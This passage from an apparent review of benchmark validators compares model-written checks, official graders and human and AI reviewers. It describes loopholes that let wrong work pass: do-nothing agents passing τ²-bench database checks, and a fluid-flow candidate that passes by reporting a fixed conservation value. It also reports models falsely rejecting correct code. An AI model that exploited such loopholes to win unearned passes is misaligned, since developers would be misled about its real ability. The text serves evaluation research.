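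A validator's crash can look like a judgement about the candidate, because code often catches its own crash and returns "fail". Ray ran jsonschema, an existing library for checking structured data, on 80 faulty tool calls. It accepted none of them, but only because it could not parse any. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, the researchers' own test-running software marked every test of one common type as failed, and they noticed only when the agent that had built the program rejected the supposed evidence against it. They concluded that such software should report a test it cannot run as unrun, and that their own infrastructure had caused more errors than the model-written tests.

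### Why a model's own tests miss the fault

In VerifierBench, the models could test their validators on solutions they wrote themselves. To find out why this didn't help more, Yin and colleagues read the code and working records of 16 validators by GPT-6-astra that had rejected correct work. Because all 16 were chosen for having failed, they show how the errors arise but not how common each kind is.

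For eight of the validators, the model had tested only solutions that its mistaken check allowed. One task was to fix a bug in the Python web framework Django. The validator rejected any fix that edited a file named `__init__.py`, although the task allowed such edits and the reference solution made one. The model tested a fix in a different file, saw it pass and submitted the validator, which then rejected all four correct candidates. In another harness, the same model wrote a validator that protected only the test files. This one accepted all four correct candidates. Both validators rejected all ten wrong candidates, so the extra restriction didn't catch any more of them.

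The other eight validators had never passed a complete solution, and the model submitted them anyway. One had to recognise an order containing three office items. Its list of keywords included "headset" but not "headphones", so it counted two items and rejected all nine correct candidates.

Testing more wrong candidates would not have exposed either mistake. If a bad fix edits `__init__.py`, the validator correctly rejects it, though for the wrong reason. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest tracing each condition in a validator back to the task, then testing that condition with a correct solution that varies whatever the task leaves open. They haven't measured how well this works.

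### Official validators under the same test

Zhang and colleagues found many defects in official validators too. They say people wrote the validators for DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, but do not say who wrote the others. They do describe benchmark validators in general as mostly handwritten.

| Benchmark | Official validator | Defects shown by running candidates |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Shared code with expected results for each task | 57 of 146 tasks |
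| DeepSWE | Handwritten checks for each task | 36 of 106 tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam | A separate program for each task | 27 of 82 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench | Tests for each task | 6 of 33 testable tasks |
| TB-Science | Tests for each task | 3 of 39 testable tasks |

The τ²-bench figure has two parts. On 33 tasks, the validator rejected an empty attempt but accepted at least one near-miss. It rejected only 53% of the near-misses on these tasks, so an agent that skipped a required step had about an even chance of passing. On another 24 tasks, all about airlines, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. On 23 of these tasks, no other check stops it from getting full marks.

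For DeepSWE, Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changed lines at a time from the reference solution. On 36 tasks, at least one of the resulting patches still received full marks. They regard every such patch as incomplete, but some of the removed blocks may have been unnecessary, like most of the accepted alterations on Terminal-Bench, so the count of 36 may be somewhat too high. When they removed single lines instead, the count rose to 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the missing line was a comment or documentation.

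Some validators in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, accept wrong work. The validator for a task that involves loading transactions into a database compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks when all of them go to "unknown customer". Another looks for five text patterns in an analysis script and passes a solution whose survival times are random numbers. Some validators also reject valid work, such as one that gives zero for standard syntax in a job-scheduling file.

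Zhang and colleagues conclude that model-written validators mainly reject correct work, while official validators more often accept wrong work. The finding about model-written validators is well supported, because the researchers tested them on both correct and wrong candidates and VerifierBench shows the same pattern. The finding about official validators depends heavily on which candidates the researchers tried.

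The DeepSWE test used only damaged patches, so it could show whether the validator accepted incorrect work but not whether it rejected correct work. On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues examined only the altered candidates that the official tests accepted, so they would have missed any harmless alteration that the tests wrongly rejected. The τ²-bench test was fairer because it included two harmless variants for each task. The official validator never rejected one, but an extra look-up is a small change, so the validator might still reject correct work that differs more.

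However, human-written tests can evidently be too strict as well. Zhang and colleagues cite an OpenAI review in which 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, where the tests come from the original bug fixes. The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks because the tests could reject a valid solution.

### The software-revival study

Strictness was also the main problem in ReviveBench, a benchmark that Liu, Dai and colleagues introduced in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026). An agent has to get abandoned scientific software running again in ten of its tasks and rebuild an industrial program, such as a circuit simulator or an accounting system, from a specification in the other thirteen. The agent never sees the validator.

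While building and auditing the benchmark, Liu and colleagues recorded 28 defects in its validators. Of these, 24 caused false rejections, 2 caused false acceptances, and 2 were not classified. The researchers don't say who wrote the validators, but they used a language model as a coding assistant throughout the project, so it is unclear whether people or a model introduced the defects.

In all but one case, Liu and colleagues first blamed the model under test, which may explain why they found so many false rejections. People investigate when a strong model fails, but they don't investigate a wrong pass because it looks like success. The ratio of 24 to 2 therefore reflects how people notice defects as much as how often each kind occurs.

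Some tasks prescribe a method and require the result to be within a tolerance of a stored answer. The achievability probe checks whether the prescribed method can meet that tolerance. Liu and colleagues solve each case the way the specification tells the agent to, then compare the resulting error with the tolerance. The usual test, running the reference solution through the validator, can succeed even when the tolerance is impossible to meet, because the stored answer may have come from the reference solution, or both may rest on the same assumptions.

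Suppose a specification says to find the area under y = x² from 0 to 1 by the trapezium rule with steps of 0.1. This gives 0.335. The exact answer is 0.3333, so the method is off by 0.5%. If the validator stores the exact answer and allows an error of only 0.1%, every agent that follows the instructions will fail, although neither the instruction nor the check looks wrong when read separately.

On its first use, the probe found four tolerances that the prescribed methods could not meet. Liu and colleagues deleted one case because they could not show that its threshold could be reached.

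Another sign that the reference solution may be wrong is several models giving the same "wrong" answer. In one task, three models produced identical figures for foreign currency, all different from the stored answer, because the reference solution had applied a scale factor that the specification didn't mention. In another, three models produced identical logs that ran one step ahead of the reference solution. The reference solution contradicted the specification's own example, an error that comparing it with its own output could not have revealed.

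Agreement among candidates is a reason to investigate the stored answer, but it doesn't prove that answer wrong. In a third case, four candidates agreed, but the stored answer was right. The program that generated the stored answer had repaired a self-intersecting polygon before measuring its area, but the grading code had not, so they measured different polygons. Models can also make the same misreading, as can happen when they write several validation functions for one instruction.

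One of the two false acceptances came from an aggregation rule. Three criteria required success on at least 90% of cases, so a candidate could pass by succeeding on 12 of the 13 circuit designs. The failed design had a proven error, so a 10% allowance made no sense.

The more serious failure concerned a program that simulates fluid flow. A 134-line candidate did no simulation. It evaluated formulas printed in the specification and reported a fixed value of zero for a quantity that measures how well a simulation conserves mass. After Liu and colleagues renamed one field in its output, it passed every check, because the validator used the number the candidate reported instead of calculating it from the candidate's results. Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that the task showed models could write genuine flow solvers. The three strongest models had written such solvers, but the task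 did not require them.

### Searching for outputs that a validator misjudges

A fixed set of candidates tests only for the faults that its author thought of. *CodeHacker* can find others by searching for outputs that a checker misjudges. Each time the model finds such an output, it rewrites the checker and searches again, until several attempts in a row find nothing.

Claims about which outputs are valid can be mistaken, so the search uses inputs small enough to work out step by step, and a second model reviews the reasoning before the example can change the checker. People intervened in fewer than 5% of problems, mostly where checking an answer was itself a hard programming problem.

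The repairs started from the model-written checkers in *CodeContests+*. On 1,000 problems that need a custom checker, they raised the acceptance of correct programs from 95.5% to 96.6% and the rejection of wrong programs from 82.1% to 84.0%. Making a checker stricter or looser usually raises one rate and lowers the other, so a gain in both suggests that the repairs fixed real errors. Adding more demanding test inputs then raised the rejection of wrong programs to 96.1%. Evidently, most of the wrong programs that had passed did so because the inputs were weak, and fewer because the checkers were faulty.

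A simpler method is to run two validators on the same candidates and look at where they disagree. Ray compared two existing programs for checking mathematical answers. One, math-verify, accepted all 40 correct responses and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. Those ten contained the right number but did not mark it as the final answer, so accepting them is an error only if the task required a marked answer. The other program accepted all 40 correct responses and none of the wrong ones, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for math-verify. It might therefore reject correct answers in formats that this set did not include.

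### Where built candidates fall short

Candidates that a program derives from a reference solution are probably easier to judge than real attempts. An empty attempt or a truncated file is obviously wrong, while an agent's failed attempt may be complete and plausible and differ from a correct one in a single detail. The correct candidates are also easy to judge. On SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues used the reference fix, an empty patch and the reference fix with one line removed. They included no correct fix that differed from the reference, so a validator that accepted only the reference approach would score perfectly.

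The labels can be wrong too. When an official validator is too lenient, the comparison penalizes a stricter, more accurate one. Suppose an official validator passes ten candidates that skipped a required identity check, and a new validator rejects them. The comparison records ten false rejections, and a developer who trusts it may remove the correct check. Zhang and colleagues exclude the tasks and candidates where they found the official validator wrong, but errors they haven't found remain in the labels. These errors could explain some of the model-written validators' apparent strictness, but not why those validators reject so many reference solutions.

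## Reviewing a validator by reading it

Running candidates exposes a fault in a validator only if some candidate triggers it. When a verdict looks wrong, a person still has to read the task and the code to decide which is at fault. Many benchmarks rely on reading alone. CCTU, for example, accepted a task's code once two students in a row found nothing to change. The value of such a review depends on how often readers notice a real fault and how often they object to correct code.

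### Programmers and model-written assertions

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured both in a controlled experiment with 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. They chose 26 functions from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and paired each with two assertions written by older OpenAI models. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if the function's result fails some condition, so it acts as a small validator.

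One assertion in each pair was correct and the other was not. An assertion counted as incorrect if it raised an error on at least one right result. The faulty assertions were therefore too strict, which is also the most common fault in model-written validators. (A "correct" assertion never rejected a right result, but it could still let wrong ones through.)

Each programmer judged up to ten assertions. They saw the function's description and its code, which they could assume was right, and in most cases a comment explaining the assertion. They decided whether the assertion was correct and rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

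| | Correct assertions | Incorrect assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate judgements | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Average time when accurate | 103 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Average time when mistaken | 108 seconds | 97 seconds |

The programmers accepted 74% of the sound assertions and 51% of the faulty ones, so reading helped them tell the two apart, but not by much. Their confidence averaged about 4 whether they were right or wrong, so a developer can't use a reviewer's confidence to decide which checks need a second look. The mistaken approvals were also the quickest judgements.

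The largest gap was on a function that returns the sorted, unique elements that two lists share. The faulty assertion rebuilt the expected answer by keeping every value in the first list that was also in the second. A condition that seemed to handle duplicates counted values in the result instead of in the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the assertion compared the right answer, [1], with [1, 1] and raised an error. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the fault, while 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function. These percentages are rough because only a dozen or so people judged each assertion. The pattern was reversed on a function about matching parentheses, where most people rejected the correct assertion.

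Accurate comments brought no significant improvement, though Kaufman and colleagues had expected them to help. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to lower accuracy than accurate comments did, and to higher confidence than no comment at all. This matters for validators because models routinely explain the code they write. Neither years of programming nor practice in writing assertions predicted who would judge well.

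A follow-up study suggests why people miss these faults. Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They often compared the assertion with the description clause by clause, which works well when a clause is missing but less well when every clause is present and one behaves wrongly. A more reliable method is to think of a correct result that the assertion might reject. The programmers did this in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion faulty, but in 14 of those 18 they did it to confirm a fault they already suspected. They relied at least partly on intuition for 12 of the 50 judgements, and 7 of those 12 were wrong.

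These numbers are discouraging for a benchmark that depends on code review. If each reader misses 51% of faulty checks and the readers' errors are independent, two readers will both miss 26% of the faults. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because some faults are much harder to see than others. If 90% of readers miss a fault, as with the duplicates, there is an 81% chance that two readers will both miss it.

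False alarms are a problem too. If 100 of 1,000 checks were faulty, a reader as accurate as these programmers would flag 49 of the faulty checks and 235 of the 900 sound ones. Each unnecessary repair could introduce a new fault.

Reviewers who know a benchmark well and spend more than two minutes on each check may do better than this, but they usually have to read much longer code. The validators in Agents' Last Exam average more than 500 lines, while most assertions in the experiment were a single statement.

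### Comparing the parts of a task

Someone who reads only the validator can't tell when it tests for something the task never requested. BenchGuard, the auditing tool in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, therefore gives a language model the instruction, the reference solution, the evaluation script and the environment description in a single prompt.

The prompt sets out six phases. The model works out what the task requires, then traces the reference solution and the evaluation script line by line. Next it looks for gaps and contradictions in the instruction, and for faults in the environment such as wrong file paths. A gap counts only if an agent could not fill it by inspecting the environment. For example, an agent can find a column name by opening the data file, but it cannot discover which statistical threshold the task's author had in mind.

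In the last phase, the model merges two findings if a single fix would resolve both, and splits a finding that contains two concerns if one could be fixed without the other. Each finding must cite the relevant lines and include a severity and a probability that the defect is real. The tool discards findings with a probability below 0.3.

One of the defects reported in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* was in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. The instruction called for an ordered list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule's structure as a string of characters (ethanol is "CCO"). The evaluation script checked for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instruction would fail however good its list was. The instruction and the script each look reasonable alone, and the fault had survived several rounds of review by the benchmark's creators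 and nine subject specialists. In another task, the instruction named one data file and the reference solution read a different one. The paper attributes such mismatches to the creators' familiarity with their own solutions, which makes their unstated choices seem obvious to them.

BenchGuard's developers reported 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. Because the list came from the audit itself, it doesn't show how many defects the audit missed, but it does allow a comparison between models. Claude Opus 4.6 found 10 of the 12 by itself, and 11 when it could also read a program that an agent had written for the task. GPT-5.4 went from 7 to 10 with the same help. Such a program can help because an actual attempt at the task can reveal an assumption that the instruction never states.

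BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a more independent test. Experts had re-reviewed 50 of its tasks without BenchGuard and revised 17 of them, correcting 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of the 24, while the best single model identified 13. A language model matched the findings to the experts' issues, and the combined total fell to 19 or 17 when other models did the matching. The whole audit cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

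These results provide limited evidence about validation code because most of the defects were elsewhere. Of the 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, only the one involving drug names is listed as a fault in the evaluation script, while seven are listed under the instruction and four under the reference solution. On BIXBench, 21 of the 24 issues were gaps in the instruction, three were errors in the reference solution, and none was in the evaluation. The prompt tells the model to blame the instruction in doubtful cases, which affects the split on ScienceAgentBench. Even so, the 83.3% mostly measures how well models notice vague instructions. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* also does not say whether people or models wrote the evaluation scripts.

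### Match rates and precision

The 83.3% is recall, the share of known issues that the audit found. A developer who has to read the findings also needs to know their precision, the share that are real defects. The five models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, but dividing 20 by 383 would not give their precision, because several models often report the same issue and a finding that isn't on the experts' list may still be real. In one task, the reference solution removed two samples that the instruction never mentioned. All five models flagged this but the experts had not, so comparing the findings with the experts' list counts five plausible findings as failures.

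BenchGuard's developers sorted the 272 findings that matched no expert issue:

| Type of finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaint about scoring, with no demonstrated harm | 112 |
| Objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information that the agent already has | 44 |
| Valid clarification that doesn't affect scoring | 44 |
| Concrete contradiction that could change the answer | 24 |

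The 24 contradictions concern only five tasks. Another 111 of the 383 findings matched an expert issue at least partly. Together, these 135 findings, or 35% of the total, point to something that could matter. This is a rough estimate of precision, because the developers sorted the findings themselves, nobody has confirmed the contradictions, and a partial match identifies the right area but not the exact fault.

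A precision of about a third would still be acceptable, since the sorting took less than an hour. Keeping only the issues that at least three models identified would leave less to read, but it would also cut the expert issues found from 20 to 11. The model's stated probability is not a safe filter either. BenchGuard labels a finding "confirmed" if the model gives it a probability of 0.8 or more, and its developers warn that these labels are uncalibrated.

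### An auditor and a refuter

Zhang and colleagues went further in their audit of Agents' Last Exam by trying to disprove each finding and then to demonstrate it. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built that benchmark with more than 250 industry experts, who supplied the tasks and specified how to evaluate them. Engineers tested the resulting code in trial runs, and a committee of experts checked that the tolerances were neither too tight nor too loose. Sun and colleagues don't say whether a model helped write the code.

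A language model agent, the auditor, read the validators of 82 tasks, about 43,000 lines in all, and reported suspected defects. A second agent, the refuter, saw only one finding and the source code. It tried to reject the finding, and any doubt was enough to do so. It could argue that the auditor had misread the code, invented numbers or exaggerated the severity, that the faulty lines could never run, that another check would catch the problem first, or that the behaviour was intended.

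Where they could, Zhang and colleagues then turned a surviving finding into an actual solution, ran the validator on it, and counted the finding as confirmed only if the solution got the predicted score.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported by the auditor | 723 |
| Cited code that exists | 715 |
| Survived the refuter | 158 |
| Tested by execution | 70 |
| – confirmed | 36 |
| – refuted | 2 |
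| – failed to run | 1 |
| – inconclusive | 31 |

Of the findings the refuter rejected, 83% described intended behaviour or overstated the severity, and only 4% came from the auditor misreading the code or making up numbers. The auditor's main difficulty was evidently judging which oddities in the code were faults.

Of the 38 tests with a clear result, 36 confirmed the finding. This high rate applies only to findings that had survived the refuter and that someone could turn into a solution. Another 31 tests were inconclusive because the reference solution itself failed to get full marks in the researchers' set-up. Nobody tested a sample of the rejected findings, and the refuter may well have discarded real defects, because it rejected findings on any doubt.

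The estimated number of faulty validators therefore depends heavily on the standard of proof. Execution confirmed at least one defect in 27 of the 82 tasks. The number rises to 62 if we count every finding that survived the refuter, including those that nobody tested by execution.

As a control, Zhang and colleagues gave the auditor one validator they had written to be correct and one with a planted defect. The auditor reported no problems in the first and found the defect in the second. Two programs are too few to estimate how often it raises false alarms.

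Other research suggests that false alarms are common when models compare code with a written requirement. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a correct and a faulty solution to each of more than 700 programming tasks and asked whether each solution met the task description. The models judged candidate solutions rather than validators, but reviewing a validator requires much the same comparison. On HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26% of the correct solutions when it had to answer only yes or no, and 36% when it also had to explain its answer and propose a fix. For GPT-4o, an older model, the rate rose from 26% to 73%. Neither model accepted more than 2.4% of the faulty HumanEval solutions.

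Nearly half of the reasons the models gave for rejecting correct code were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often without an example. Another 14% were requirements that were not in the description. The programmers in the assertion experiment made the opposite error more often, approving about half of the faulty code. The two studies suggest that a model's objections need more checking than its approvals, but they used different materials, so they don't prove that people and models differ in general.

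Jin and Chen checked the objections by running code. When a model rejected a solution and proposed a fix, they ran the original and the fixed version on the same tests. They overruled the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed. Averaged over the five models, false rejections on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. Part of this drop follows from the method itself, because the tests included the benchmark's own, which the correct solutions are supposed to pass. Trusted tests like these usually don't exist for a new validator.

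### People and agents on the same tasks

The clearest comparison of human and model reviewers comes from OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent adds a feature to existing software and hidden tests check the result. The tests come from pull requests, the code changes that developers submit to a project, and were not written by a model for the benchmark. Because they were written to check one particular change, they can easily reject a different solution that works equally well.

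OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). It withdrew the recommendation that July, when it published the audit as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286. OpenAI then ran two reviews of these. In one, agents investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. The agents could run the tests and search the project's code for conventions that might settle an ambiguity. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers read each task and formed an opinion before consulting the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

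The reviewers and the agents chose the same category in 74% of cases. They differed most on tests that check too little of the requested feature. The engineers saw this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The agents may have reported fewer because a wrong pass attracts less attention than a failure, as in ReviveBench.

The 30% could be too low because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the count misses any faults in them. It could also be too high. The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, and without some sound tasks mixed in, there is no way to tell how often they would have called a sound task broken.

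A model can still pass some tasks that reviewers called "broken". The best model scored 80.3% on the 731 tasks, so it failed about 144. It must therefore have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the first review called broken, or at least 105 of the engineers' 249. Weak tests explain some of these passes. In other cases the model presumably met a requirement missing from the prompt, either by following the project's conventions or because it had seen the original change in training.

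### Dividing the work

A reviewer should run the validator on the reference solution and an empty attempt before reading its code, because this takes little effort and catches the most obvious faults. The reviewer can then read the code to look for the faults that remain.

Models are well suited to the first search because they can compare every instruction with every script for a few dollars and find mismatches that specialists have overlooked. But they report far more mismatches than anyone needs to fix, so each finding should come with a candidate that the validator is predicted to misjudge. If the validator doesn't return the predicted verdict, the developer can drop the finding. A refuter can narrow the findings further, if someone also tests a sample of those it rejects.

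Someone still has to decide the correct verdict on the candidate, and that is the best use of people's time, especially in specialised fields. The only BIXBench issue that all five models missed entirely was the meaning of "frequency ratio" in one task, which the experts had to clarify.

People may also decide more accurately if they judge an example instead of code. Nine in ten programmers overlooked the fault in the assertion about shared elements. If they had seen the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the result [1] and the verdict "fail", most would probably have noticed the mistake at once. Kaufman and colleagues didn't test this format, but the programmers who thought aloud used such examples to settle their doubts.

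A developer can estimate how many faults any reviewer misses by planting faults in the code beforehand. If reviewers find 20 of 40 planted faults and also find 30 real ones, the code probably had about 60 real faults, of which about 30 remain. This estimate is too low if the planted faults are easier to spot than the real ones. The developer can measure false alarms in a similar way, by including checks known to be sound and counting how many the reviewers flag.

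## Choosing and combining checks with labelled outputs

A developer who has a few hundred labelled outputs can use them to decide which checks to keep and how much weight to give each one. SPADE decided which to keep by choosing the smallest adequate set from a fixed pool of assertions. Later methods also rewrite checks in response to their errors, or combine many unreliable checks statistically to limit the effect of any single one's errors. Language models write the checks in all of these methods, and the main risk is that the checks overfit the labelled outputs.

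### Searching for a set of checks

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, look for a few Python functions whose combined verdict matches the labels. The procedure runs as follows:

1. A language model reads the task description and some labelled outputs, and proposes up to three sets of checks.
2. A program runs each set on all the labelled outputs and scores it.
3. The same model, now acting as a critic, receives the code of the best-scoring set with up to ten false acceptances and ten false rejections. It lists the loopholes, the over-restrictions, the redundant or weak checks and anything that is missing.
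4. The model then acts as a modifier and writes up to three edited versions. It may add, remove or replace checks, or change the aggregation rule, which is "all must pass" by default.
5. The new versions join the pool, and the cycle repeats 20 times.

The score that decides which set to edit next is

score(*n*) = F1(*n*) + α √( log(1 + *T*) / (1 + *t*(*n*)) ) − β |*V*(*n*)| + γ · Feasible(*n*).

F1 measures how well the set's verdicts match the labels. In the second term, *T* is the number of edits so far and *t*(*n*) is the number made to this set, so rarely edited sets get a bonus. |*V*(*n*)| is the number of functions in the set. Feasible(*n*) is 1 if the set passes more than half of the correct outputs and fails more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise.

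Suppose the search has made ten edits, with α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. A feasible set of three functions that has been edited three times and has an F1 of 0.60 scores 0.60 + 0.39 − 0.30 + 0.50 = 1.19. A feasible set of two functions that has never been edited and has an F1 of 0.50 scores 0.50 + 0.77 − 0.20 + 0.50 = 1.57, so the search edits it next. At the end, the search returns the set with the highest F1 and uses size only to choose between sets with similar scores.

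The labelled outputs were GPT-4.1's answers to 60 to 300 problems from each of four benchmarks: AIME (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming), ComplexFuncBench (function calls) and IFBench (instruction following). The labels came from each benchmark's own evaluator rather than people, so the search was fitted to another program's verdicts.

The final sets had between one and six functions, and F1 rose by up to 55 points. Some of this improvement is less impressive than it looks. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka don't explain exactly how they calculate F1, but their scores are consistent with the average of the F1 for passes and the F1 for failures. On that measure, a set that rejects everything scores *w* / (1 + *w*), where *w* is the share of outputs that are wrong. GPT-4.1 got 38 of the 60 AIME problems wrong, so rejecting all its answers would score 38/98, or 38.8%.

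| Benchmark | Rejecting everything | Claude Haiku 4.5, first and final set | GPT-5.4, first and final set | Gemini 3.1 Pro, first and final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 38.8 | 38.8, 73.1 | 38.8, 80.1 | 46.7, 62.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.9 | 37.8, 37.8 | 47.4, 79.6 | 38.6, 64.0 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 27.7 | 27.7, 54.0 | 30.1, 85.1 | 55.6, 96.4 |
| IFBench | 39.5 | 39.5, 59.1 | 28.5, 42.6 | 29.4, 81.5 |

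The first sets of checks from Claude Haiku 4.5 apparently rejected everything, or nearly everything, on all four benchmarks, and on LiveCodeBench the search never improved on this. The 55-point gain by GPT-5.4 on ComplexFuncBench also started barely above the score for rejecting everything. GPT-5.4 mini gained 13.8 points on IFBench, going from 25.7 to 39.5. A set that accepts everything would score 25.7 there and one that rejects everything would score 39.5, so the search may have replaced one useless set with another. The feasibility bonus should steer the search away from such sets, but it is not used to choose the final set.

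Many of the gains are still large, and a set of checks that scores 96.4 is clearly useful to some degree. It is unclear whether it would do as well on other outputs.

### What the fitted checks contain

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka print several of the final sets of checks. The LiveCodeBench set includes a function that fails any answer containing phrases such as "probably", "maybe" and "let's try". GPT-4.1 presumably left more of these remarks in programs that didn't work. But the phrases don't make a program incorrect, so a model that comments its code differently could pass the check without writing better programs, or fail it with a correct one.

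The AIME set compares the candidate's answer with a field called `reference_answer`. A language model fills in such fields before the functions run, and its prompt includes the problem and the candidate's answer but no answer key. To supply a useful value, the model would have to solve the problem or have memorized the solution, which is possible because these are public contest problems from 2024 and 2025. The comparison is ordinary code, but its result depends mostly on the value the model supplied.

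The size limit is also easy to get around, because it counts functions, not the tests inside them. One function in the final IFBench set contains more than 20 numbered tests, many of which check for the exact wording of instructions in that benchmark.

Picking the best of many sets also inflates its score. Each run tried up to 60 edited sets, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report the best of 27 runs with different values of α, β and γ. That is up to 1,620 edited sets for each model and benchmark, all scored on the same outputs. If 20 sets each judge 70% of all outputs correctly, and their errors are independent, the best of them will typically get about 81% on a sample of 60 outputs. The sets in this search are edited versions of one another, which reduces the inflation, but there are far more than 20.

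To test for overfitting, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran the final sets unchanged on answers from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4's sets still scored well on AIME (74.8) and LiveCodeBench (78.7), so they were not fitted only to GPT-4.1's answers. On ComplexFuncBench, the score of GPT-5.4's set fell from 85.1 to 49.7, the same as that of its first set. That score is probably uninformative, because a set that gives all 240 outputs the same verdict scores 49.7 only if all but three have the same label. Flash-Lite seems to have got almost everything wrong, so there were hardly any correct answers to test the set on.

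All of these transfer tests used the same problems as the search, so a check that had adapted to the wording of the IFBench instructions would transfer perfectly. The study doesn't show how the sets would perform on new problems, which is what a developer normally needs to know.

### Estimating how far to trust each check

Instead of reducing the checks to a small set, a developer can keep many and give them different weights. In *ExecRubrics* (2026), the weights come from a written rubric. A model turns each criterion into a scoring program, and the program keeps the points that the criterion had. With *p* for the points, *f* for the program's score and *m* for its maximum, the total is

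Σ *p_i f_i* / Σ *p_i m_i*, where the lower sum covers only criteria with positive points.

The weights then reflect how important each criterion is, but not how well its program works, so a criterion worth ten points keeps all ten even if its program is usually wrong.

PAJAMA estimates reliability instead. Its programs predict which of two responses to the same question is preferred, rather than returning pass or fail, but the problem of combining them is the same. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025) introduced the system with 52 programs written by GPT-4o. *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) rebuilt it with 80 programs written by Claude Opus 4.6, each addressing one of ten criteria such as relevance, readability or density of evidence.

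Each program in the newer version scores both responses, with the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It votes for the higher-scoring response if the difference exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains. The newer version uses up to 500 labelled pairs to set each program's threshold and remove the least accurate programs, which left 8 to 21 of the 80, depending on the dataset.

A statistical model then combines the votes. Let *Y* be the true preference, +1 or −1, and let *v_i* be the vote of program *i*. In its usual form, the model is

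P(*v*₁, …, *v_m* | *Y*) = (1/*Z*) exp( Σ θ_i *v_i Y* ),

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1 and θ_i is the program's weight. A program that is right with probability *a* gets the weight ½ ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), so a program that guesses at random has no influence.

The model can estimate these weights without labels, because accurate programs agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do. If programs *i* and *j* make independent errors, they agree in a share (1 + *c_i c_j*)/2 of cases, where *c_i* = 2*a_i* − 1. Three programs give three such equations, which is enough to solve for their accuracies if all three are better than chance. For example, if the first and second agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%.

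Now suppose the 90% program prefers response A and the other two programs prefer response B. A majority vote picks B. The statistical model compares odds of 9 to 1 for A with combined odds of 4 × 2.33, or 9.33 to 1, for B, so it gives A a 49% chance of being better. PAJAMA can send such a close case to a language model to decide.

### What PAJAMA achieved

The programs chose the labelled preference in 78.1% of pairs on average over five datasets, compared with 87.7% for GPT-4.1 as a judge, but they were hundreds of times faster. Sending the uncertain 42% of pairs to a small model, OLMo-3-7B, gave 82.2% accuracy, slightly better than the 81.6% that model achieved when it decided every pair. With a better judge, such as Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy kept rising as more pairs went to the model, so the programs saved money but did not improve the verdicts.

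The programs scored 81.1% and 88.8% on the two datasets labelled by GPT-4, and 70.4% and 72.2% on the two test sets labelled by people. GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop, from about 97% to between 76% and 80%, so the drop may have more to do with the difficulty of the human-labelled pairs than with the use of code.

The two versions differ on how many programs are useful. In 2025, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on one dataset rose from about 59% with three programs to 82.2% with 52, with no sign of levelling off. A majority vote among the same 52 did 5.2% worse. In 2026, Huang and colleagues drew programs at random from the larger pool, and average accuracy across five datasets rose from 62.1% with one program to 71.1% with 20, but only to 71.4% with 50. Using labels to select about 15 programs raised accuracy to 78.1%, so choosing good programs mattered more than adding more.

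Variety among the programs also mattered. When Huang and colleagues removed the ten criteria from the prompt, the model wrote repetitive programs, and only six to eight per dataset remained after filtering. Accuracy fell on four of the five datasets, in one case from 81.1% to 66.6%.

They also report that accuracy hardly changed when they cut the labelled pairs to 5%, and conclude that a few dozen labels are enough. But they used the smaller sample only for the last step, which estimates the weights from agreement and so barely needs labels. They had already chosen the thresholds and programs using the full set. It is unclear whether a few dozen labels would be enough for those choices.

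### Near-copies and shared causes of error

Estimating accuracy from agreement works only if the checks make independent errors. Suppose one check tests whether an answer addresses the question, and two others reward length, one by counting words and the other by counting sentences. Each correctly judges whether an answer is good enough about 80% of the time. The two length checks agree with each other on 95% of answers, and the first check's errors are independent of theirs.

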